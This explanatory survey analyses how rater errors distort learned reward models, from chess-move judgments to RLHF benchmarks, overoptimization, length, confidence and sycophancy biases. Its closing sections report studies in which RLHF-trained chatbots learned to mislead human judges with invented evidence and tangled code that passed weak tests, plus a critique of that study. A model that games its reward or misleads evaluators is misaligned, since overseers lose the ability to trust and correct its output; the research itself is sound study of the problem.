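People who rate the output of a very capable AI may understand the task less well than the AI does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model as the rater. One task was to find the best move in chess puzzles.

They first trained the weak model on correct solutions, then had it label new puzzles, including many that it got wrong. They trained a stronger model on those labels and compared it with an identical model trained on correct solutions. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

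gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

For instance, if the teacher solves 40% of puzzles, the student 50%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, while students closer in ability to their teachers recovered more than 40%. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share, but on the language tasks in the same study they usually recovered more.

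One possible explanation is that a more capable student can learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes along with the correct answers. A small model's mistakes are likely to follow patterns that a larger model can learn, because the same network produces all the mistakes. Another is that the teacher's labels may be too unreliable to draw out what the student already knows about chess. The overall accuracy figures don't distinguish these explanations. One could distinguish them by checking whether, on puzzles that neither model has trained on, the student gives the teacher's wrong move more often than other wrong moves.

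Burns and colleagues got better results on the chess puzzles when they used the weak model to train a slightly stronger one, then used that model to train the next, so that no student was far ahead of its teacher. This method is not easy to apply to human raters, because the first model would still have to learn from people, and any mistake it copied from them could pass to all the later models.

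## What each error pattern does to a learned reward

Given enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model sets the score gap between two options to match how often raters prefer one to the other. Each kind of error researchers have found in chess and Go players' judgments should therefore produce a particular mistake in the scores. The predictions calculated below take one error pattern at a time and, unless stated otherwise, assume plenty of data. Nobody seems to have tested them in a reward model trained on chess or Go judgments.

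### Constant random error

Suppose raters misclick at the same rate whichever answer they prefer. If 90% of raters prefer A to B but 20% of clicks are wrong, A's recorded share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. It would stay ahead at any error rate below 50%, so more data will recover the ranking. With a recorded majority of 60%, about 100 independent judgments put the right option ahead roughly 97% of the time. Reaching the same reliability with a majority of 51% takes about 10,000 judgments.

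Slips distort large gaps more than small ones. If raters slip 2% of the time, no gap in the learned reward can exceed ln(98/2), or 3.9, however bad the worse option is. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which raters compare A and B only with a third option, C, and prefer B to C 98% of the time. If they prefer A to C 99.99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that they would choose A over B 99.5% of the time. If they prefer A to C 98.01% of the time, it implies a nearly even split. A few slips in an easy comparison can therefore hide a large difference between two good options.

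Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested the effect of random error on language models. A large reward model stood in for the truth, and smaller ones learned from up to 300,000 of its choices between answers. In one version, random noise reversed 33.6% of the choices, mostly where the answers were similar in quality. The best true reward the small models could achieve still rose with the amount of data in much the same way, though the fit to the predicted curve was slightly worse.

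### A shared preference for what looks good at first

When elite players choose between two moves that an engine rates as equal, about 58% pick the one that looked better in a shallow search. A reward model trained on these choices would learn a score gap of ln(58/42), or 0.32, where the true gap is zero.

That is a small error, but training a second AI on the scores can magnify it. Developers usually train the second AI to maximize

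expected score − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the AI's answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the AI originally chose two answers equally often, the odds between them become exp(0.32/β), or (58/42)^(1/β).

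| β | Share of the more appealing option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

So at β = 0.1, an even split becomes about 96 to 4. The change raises the expected score by 0.15, while the penalty is only 0.05. If the options are equal, the true value of the AI's choices stays the same. But if appeal and quality add up in the score, the AI will also favor the appealing option when it is slightly worse, as long as its lower quality reduces the score by less than 0.32.

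Regan notes that the 58–42 split counts only cases where the player chose one of the two moves. The players were choosing among all their legal moves, and might divide differently if shown only those two. The 58% is also an average. If four ties in five split 50–50 and the fifth split 90–10, the reward model would learn no gap in most ties and a gap of 2.2 in the rest. In those remaining ties, an AI trained with β = 0.1 would almost never choose the less appealing move.

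### Noise that depends on the option

Salant and Spenkuch found that players misjudge complex moves more often than simple ones. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B, and a rater's impression of each option equals its true value plus normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both options, the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The rater then prefers A 92% of the time, and the fitted reward gap is about 2.5. If A is complex and its noise has a standard deviation of 2, while B's stays at 0.5, the rater prefers A only 69% of the time and the fitted gap is about 0.8.

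Unlimited data does not remove this error, because it only makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains why for a related model in which the noise depends on the question. Multiplying the true gap and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we can't tell from choices alone whether raters see a small difference clearly or a large one poorly.

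The model still ranks A above B in this example, but it can misorder options that raters compare only indirectly. Suppose raters compare a simple option and a complex one only with a third option, C, which has a value of 0 and a noise of 0.5.

| | True value | Noise | Preferred to C | Score above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple option | 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 2.5 |
| Complex option | 2 | 2 | 83% | 1.6 |

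The complex option is better than the simple one but gets a lower score. If raters also compared these two directly, as often as they compared the other pairs, they would prefer the complex option 69% of the time and the model would rank all three options correctly.

Complexity has the opposite effect on bad options and raises their scores. An option worth 1 less than C would score about 2.5 below it if simple, but only 0.8 below it if complex. A reward model trained on these raters' judgments should therefore underrate good complex answers and overrate bad ones.

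These examples assume that raters are as likely to overrate an option as to underrate it by the same amount. Without that assumption, even unlimited direct comparisons can produce the wrong order. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking decision-making programs by their results, gives an example. One program scores 1 in 70% of its trials and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.7. Another always scores 0.8 or 0.9, an average of 0.85. The first wins about 70% of the comparisons between them, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks it higher. Raters would cause the same problem if they usually overrated a risky move slightly and occasionally underrated it by a lot.

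### Error that grows with the advantage

Elite players make larger errors when one side is ahead. A reward model trained on the choices of the 2500-rated player in Regan and Haworth's example would give the same half-pawn difference a score gap of 1.39 in a level position, but 0.94 when the player is two pawns ahead and 0.85 when two pawns behind.

The order is right in each case, but the scale shrinks toward the extremes, so the learned reward understates how much better an excellent option is than a good one. This matters when the outcome of an AI's choice is uncertain. As a rough illustration, suppose the learned score equals ln(1 + advantage), following the scaling in Regan and Haworth's model. A guaranteed advantage of one pawn scores ln 2, or 0.69. An even chance of three pawns or nothing averages 1.5 pawns, but its expected score is half of ln 4, also 0.69. An AI trained on this score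 would treat the two as equally good, which is too cautious.

### Missing comparisons

A Bradley–Terry model can place two options on the same scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If annotators compare good moves only with other good moves, and blunders only with other blunders, adding 10 to every blunder's score would not change how well the model fits. In practice, a neural network would give each blunder a score similar to those of the moves it resembles. This is one reason selective annotation led chess programs to undervalue material.

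Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure called connectivity, which is high when the training comparisons determine the score differences needed later. In simulations, connectivity was low when the rejected options were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, and low connectivity reliably accompanied poor accuracy. They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested every model on questions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, one trained on another general dataset ranked 78%, and two trained on datasets with more emphasis on safety ranked 74% and 75%. The two safety datasets also had the lowest connectivity to the test questions.

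Pukdee and colleagues also prove what the model learns when no set of scores can match the raters' choices. Training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the recorded ones, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. The choice of pairs therefore affects where the model will be wrong. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points otherwise.

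The compromise can reverse a tendency in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so no scores can reproduce all three preferences. The raters' choices, on a weighted average, favor the trait that a and b share, but the fitted scores penalize it.

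### Selecting the best of many options

In best-of-n sampling, an AI produces n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chosen answer is likely to be one that the model overrates.

For example, suppose the options' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each option's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

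| n | Average score of the chosen option | Its average true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The proxy error of a randomly chosen option averages zero, but that of the highest-scoring of n = 1,000 options averages 2.29. True value still improves, but only half as much as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when value and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the score's increase that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the increase would be real.

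Picking the highest-scoring answer can backfire when the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct ones. Suppose half of an AI's answers are correct and half are wrong, and scores are normally distributed within each group. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among answers that score above 1.5, 70% are correct, but this falls to half above 2 and 2% above 3. The highest-scoring of ten answers would therefore usually be correct, while the highest-scoring of several thousand would almost always be wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers, and finds that a wide spread among incorrect answers can cause overoptimization.

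Complexity could produce this pattern when raters compare each answer rarely or never, because the reward model's scores would probably be less accurate for complex answers. If raters compare each answer many times, their noise would instead pull the scores of complex answers toward the middle. Best-of-n selection would then favor good simple answers over better complex ones.

### Rare large errors

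A few large errors can matter more than many small ones. Suppose the score equals the true value for 999 options in 1,000, and those values follow the same bell curve as before. The remaining option is a trap, like an unsound sacrifice that looks winning, with a true value of −5 and a score of +5.

| n | Average true value without traps | Chance of choosing a trap | Average true value with traps |
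|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5% | 1.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63% | −1.97 |

True value rises at first and then collapses. A test on randomly chosen pairs would give little warning of the collapse, because the score would misrank only about 1 pair in 500.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the effect of extreme selection depends on the distribution of errors. Errors have a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Normally distributed errors have a light tail. Suppose errors are independent of true value, which has no upper limit. If large errors become rare as quickly as they do in a normal distribution, the average true value of the chosen options rises without limit as the minimum score for choosing them rises. If the errors have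 a heavy tail, and very good options are rare enough by comparison, that average eventually falls back to the average for a random choice.

The usual KL penalty does not solve this problem. Suppose that, because of errors, one answer in a million scores about 1,000. Training the AI to give such answers once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1, with a KL of only 0.006. If one answer in 100 million scores about 10,000, giving those answers once in ten thousand times raises the average by the same amount, with about a seventh of the KL. An AI can therefore get a much higher average score with almost no penalty, while its typical answers are no better.

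Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two public reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot, and the score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They then used an optimization method to search for text with extreme scores, but found only small gains, from text that the chatbot would almost never write. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but warn that future reward models may differ.

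They also say that errors are probably not independent of true value in practice. In chess and Go, a tempting move that loses by force has a large positive error because its true value is so low. KataGo can estimate a high chance of winning in a ring position that it is about to lose. An estimate of winning chances can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so these errors can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. They can still act like the traps in the table.

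### Overoptimization with a known true reward

Measuring overoptimization directly requires knowing the true reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model as a substitute. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained much smaller proxy models on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized an AI's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward closely followed

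gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the AI itself instead of selecting among its answers, they found a different curve, d × (a − b × ln d).

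Larger proxy reward models and more data led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers did not noticeably worsen overoptimization. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL, though this result may depend on the training settings.

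The labels in this experiment contained no rater error, since they always favored the answer with the higher gold model score. The overoptimization came from the proxies' limited size and data. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain it, because they would make optimization less effective without making the gold reward fall. The experiment also can't show the effect of a bias that raters share, because any such bias the gold model had learned from people would count as part of the true reward.

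*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train an AI directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

Aouad and colleagues extended the theory to the amount of data. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows in proportion to

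√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization gains nothing and risks overoptimization. More data also helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, increases the square root of log M by only 40%. The theory covers random error in the labels but not a shared bias.

A reward model's accuracy on fixed test pairs does not reliably predict what happens when an AI is optimized against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out their verdicts. Those that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed tests, but an AI trained with them usually ended up with a lower gold reward. Some partly trained reward models also gave better results than the finished versions. Similarly, the chess engine Crafty played worse as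 tuning brought it closer to the annotators' verdicts.

Several methods are meant to limit the damage from overoptimization. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n sampling is as good as any method at winning comparisons if the developer picks the right n, but can overoptimize if n is too large. It proposes a variant that stays closer to the AI's usual answers and does not get worse as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) presents a way to make the selection more pessimistic without retraining the reward model. It also cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it. Combining models that all learned from the same raters would not remove a bias that the raters share.

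### Wrong assumptions about human choice

The Bradley–Terry formula is a theory of how people choose, and researchers have studied what happens when such theories are wrong. Much of this work is about inferring rewards from people's actions rather than from comparisons. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, then tried to infer what those people wanted. They found that treating a biased person as rational apart from random noise could be worse than ignoring their behavior.

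When the program was given a correct model of a person's bias, however, it often learned more from them than from a perfectly rational person. For example, a far-sighted driver might behave the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake in the wrong lane, which reveals the preference. A program given only the type of bias, not its exact strength, still did better than one that treated the person's errors as random noise.

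How much a slightly wrong theory matters depends on the kind of mistake. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of behavior can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But their construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition, they prove a much more reassuring limit:

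average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behavior

The error in the model of behavior is a KL divergence, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish between possible rewards.

The 58–42 preference illustrates this limit. If the options are equal, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50–50 split, and the KL divergence between the two splits is only 0.013. With c at about 0.23 for gaps of this size, the squared error in the reward can be at most about 0.11, and it is actually 0.32², or about 0.10. A small error in the theory of choice therefore leads to a small error in the reward, as the theorem guarantees, but training with β = 0.1 still turns the reward error into a 96–4 split.

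*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is more pessimistic, finding that a very wide class of behavioral models can't guarantee accurate inferences under arbitrarily small changes in the observed behavior. The two results are compatible because this one concerns guarantees against every possible change, while the more optimistic one assumes that behavior varies smoothly with the reward.

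A model can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some mistakes of this type are much more harmful than others. In the worst case, a robot treats the worst available option as the person's choice and infers nearly the opposite of what they want. Programs that learn from chess moves make a mild mistake of this type when they treat every other legal move as rejected, because a player who takes the first satisfactory move may never have looked at a better one.

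Raters may also disagree with the developer about what they are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that raters' preferences depend on what they think the AI will be able to do next, and gives an upper bound on the resulting harm based on how wrong those beliefs are. A chess coach faces the same issue when deciding whether to recommend a strong move that a student can't follow up.

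### Methods that model rater error

Many recent methods estimate how reliable each rater is. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. If q is 0.6, a preference that should appear 90% of the time appears only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. Given q, a model can recover the original reward gap of 2.2. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also learns rewards and reliability together, and *PEBS* (2026) adjusts the reward model's calibration for each rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with circumstances and estimates how uncertain the learned reward is.

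These methods should work well against careless raters but less well against mistakes that raters share. Without an independent standard, a model has to estimate each rater's reliability largely from agreement with the others, so it may score an expert who correctly rejects a common error as unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to comparisons on which raters agree. If Go professionals had rated early 3-3 invasions before 2017, this method would probably have given more weight to their mistaken belief that the invasions were bad.

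Using only the direction of the majority preference, and not its size, could help with noise that depends on complexity. As long as overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, the majority will prefer the better option even when it is complex. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) takes this approach, and it continued to perform well in simulations where the assumed formula for choices was wrong, while most rival methods did much worse. But the method would still learn the 58–42 preference, because the majority is biased in that case.

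Another approach is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to make raters behave more like the assumed model. Raters' choices moved closer to that model when they were shown information they would not normally have.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) targets systematic error by using a language model to estimate how likely each recorded preference is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and giving less weight to the preferences more likely to be biased. The paper tests this method on questions with known answers, using simulated raters who usually prefer the biased answer.

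| Ratio of biased to correct labels | Correct answers, ordinary training | Correct answers, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the AI answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. The exponential formula predicts the collapse under ordinary training. A 3-to-1 preference gives a score gap of ln 3, or 1.1, which at β = 0.1 would turn even odds into about 59,000 to 1. Lowering the weight of every comparison equally did not help, presumably because it changes the size of the gap but not its direction.

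The method worked only when the language model could recognize the bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. In chess, an engine could flag moves that look good only in a shallow search. But where experts share a mistake and no program is known to be better, a language model trained largely on expert writing might not notice the mistake.

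## Whether reward models for language show the predicted errors

A program can check some of a chatbot's answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass tests. On these tasks, researchers can compare a reward model's choices with the truth, much as tablebases let them grade chess moves. They can also compare the choices with human votes and see where the votes differ from the truth.

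### Preference and correctness

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that uses both standards. The first part has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. The second part has 2,555 prompts in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 32 answers, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect. The reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

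Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same chatbot. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies without knowing which was which, and their 12,190 votes were used to give each copy a score similar to an Elo rating. The original chatbot, without this training, scored 1178. In the table, the preference figures cover only the harder prompts and come from the benchmark's web page, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

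| Reward model | Agrees with human votes | Picks the correct answer | Score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
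| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced a chatbot that visitors liked no better than the original. The best chatbot scored 38 points higher than the original, enough to win about 55% of votes against it.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on human preference predicted the trained chatbot's score better than its accuracy on correctness did. In the table, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.60. Without Athene-RM-70B, they fall to 0.55 and 0.33, so nine reward models are too few to measure either correlation precisely or to establish that the two differ.

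Human votes also decided which trained chatbot was better. If voters prefer long answers, a reward model that gives long answers higher scores will do well on the preference test and produce a chatbot that wins votes, whether or not its answers are more accurate. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, including length and formatting, the preference test predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness test predicted them as well as before. This would be expected if part of the preference test's advantage came from a shared preference for certain styles, but the change was small.

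The reward models may predict what people like better than their low agreement with human votes suggests. Each label is one person's vote, so even a perfect model of the majority's opinion would disagree with many of them. If 70% of visitors would prefer the first answer in every pair, no model could agree with more than 70% of the votes on average. Combining several large language models as judges gave 68.6% agreement on the harder prompts, only two points above the best reward model.

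### Newer benchmarks

Later benchmarks have mostly moved toward testing correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The best model tested picked it 98% of the time when the bad answers were off topic and 97% on safety questions, but only 78% in mathematics and 66% when the prompt contained an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. JudgeBench, as described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), has 620 pairs of answers labelled by objective correctness instead of preference.

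Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on other tasks, most of which have checkable answers. Scores on the benchmark predicted performance on these tasks well, with a correlation of 0.87. They were much worse at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good chatbots, as long as they were built from the same family of language models as the chatbot and trained on similar prompts. Reward models that didn't meet these conditions produced significantly worse chatbots, even when they had top scores on the benchmark.

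The mismatch may be due to missing comparisons, because a chatbot from another family may write answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. But changing the family also changes what the reward model had learned before it was trained on comparisons, so the experiment does not isolate this cause.

*R-Align* (2026) found an even weaker connection for reward models that write out their reasoning. Their accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the results after training. A score that also considered whether the reasoning was sound correlated at above 0.9. A reward model can apparently choose the right answer for a bad reason, which then matters when training produces new answers. Accuracy was similarly misleading for the annotated chess games, where a one-point difference hid a difference of more than 300 Elo points.

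Reward models' agreement with individual voters has changed little. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), five open reward models agreed with 57% to 64% of the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

### Length

The preference for long answers closely resembles the preference for chess moves that look good in a shallow search. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of human votes on the harder prompts, and three of the nine reward models in the table agreed with fewer. If two answers were otherwise equal, a 59.8–40.2 split in favor of the longer one would give a learned score gap of 0.40, slightly more than the 0.32 from the 58–42 split in chess.

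Unlike the tied chess moves, the two answers may differ in quality, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. But length does not seem to be a good guide when there is a right answer. In the correctness test, the longer answer was the correct one in only 46% of pairs overall and 31% in programming. The test used different prompts from the ones people voted on, so it can't show how many votes for longer answers were mistakes.

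Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, controlled for correctness by rewriting correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one that was almost three times as long. An unbiased reward model should score the two correct versions above the wrong solution equally often.

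All five reward models tested had a significant length bias, but its direction varied. An older model did no better than chance at choosing between correct and wrong solutions of similar length, but usually preferred the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models became more likely to prefer the wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

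So the bias in a current reward model may come from the developer's correction rather than the raters. Developers can add a further correction during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on the scores of one of the five models, minus a penalty for length. If the reward model already scores long answers too low, the penalty would add to that bias.

### Confidence and agreement with the user

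Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that express doubt. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answers to knowledge and reasoning questions, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. A reward model with this bias would penalize a chess writer for calling an unresolved endgame "probably a draw", even though the doubt is justified.

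A fairly simple correction reduced this bias. Fein and colleagues computed the average difference between each reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then removed the component along that difference before the model calculated its score. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they could answer correctly, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The same method reduced bias for or against longer answers.

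It did not work well on sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. This bias still appeared in the five models, and Fein and colleagues found that no single component accounts for it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates surface features differently. A language model rewrites an answer to make it vaguer, for example, and then rewrites that version to make it precise at about the same length.

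*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when training on a reward model makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under light training, this happens if answers that agree with the user get higher scores on average than answers that correct them. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough. In the experiments, the reward favored agreement on many prompts, and this predicted how the chatbot's behavior changed. Training can also reduce sycophancy, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes in a survey of this work that the effect depends on the bias in the comparison data.

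The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training, and a rater bias does the most damage on questions where the chatbot was already unsure. A score gap of 0.32 with a β of 0.1 turns an even split into 96–4. The same values would raise a chatbot's rate of agreement with a false belief from 1% to 20%, but from 0.01% to only 0.25%.

### Complex answers and shared mistakes

Reward models also do worse on harder questions. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, the nine reward models picked the correct answer 63–79% of the time on mathematics problems, but 53–59% on graduate-level science questions. Some of the science errors may not be real, because the questions are multiple choice and a chatbot can guess the right option after faulty reasoning. A reward model that gives such an answer a low score because of its reasoning is then counted as wrong.

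The reward models' errors do not show how often people would make the same mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human error on two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the help of an argument written by a chatbot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. The participants were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they were wrong 31% of the time.

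The programming task also gives a rare indication of how much of the error was systematic. The students' judgments had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with each other. If the students' mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The students must therefore have wrongly accepted or rejected many of the same programs.

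A likely reason is that the students used the same method. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and usually avoided large or complicated inputs, so most of them would wrongly approve a program that failed only on such inputs. A rule that approved any program that passed the two easiest official tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgments, which was higher than the correlation between their judgments and whether the programs were correct. A reward model trained on these judgments would learn to score programs by whether they pass easy tests, and adding judgments from more students who used the same method would not correct this.

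This resembles the shared preference for chess moves that a shallow search does not refute. The sample is small, though, and the students all judged output from chatbots built from the same model, so the size of the effect may differ for other raters.

### What happens after training

Wen and colleagues mainly asked whether training on ratings makes a chatbot's mistakes harder to spot. For the passage questions, they trained one chatbot with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they used the rule about the two easiest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

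| Task and reward | Human error before | Human error after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained chatbots' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, they judged the answers less accurately than they would have by guessing. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

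The chatbots' answers had become harder to check. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained chatbot's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

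This is the predicted effect of selecting answers by an imperfect score when people also overrate many of the answers that the reward scores too high. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the chatbot's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Later work has cast doubt on how often this would happen in practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the experiment's code that the reward models for the passage questions never received the passage. The chatbot was given only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Because the chatbot could hardly learn to answer correctly, or the reward model to reward correct answers, the only way left to raise the score was to sound convincing. In the programming tasks, the experiment's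 code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer chatbot and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the text again but kept the newer chatbot, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall while the reward rose. The full text therefore made a large difference, but at least one other change also mattered.

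The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, the other reward model or the programming experiment. The original measurements still show that training a chatbot can make people worse at judging its answers, but they come from a setup in which the chatbot had little chance of improving its score by being right. Wen's team told the critics that they had left the information out deliberately, as part of a realistic setup, although the paper does not mention this. The setup may be realistic for questions that neither the chatbot nor the reward model can answer, but much less so for questions that the chatbot can learn to answer.

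### Feedback and expertise

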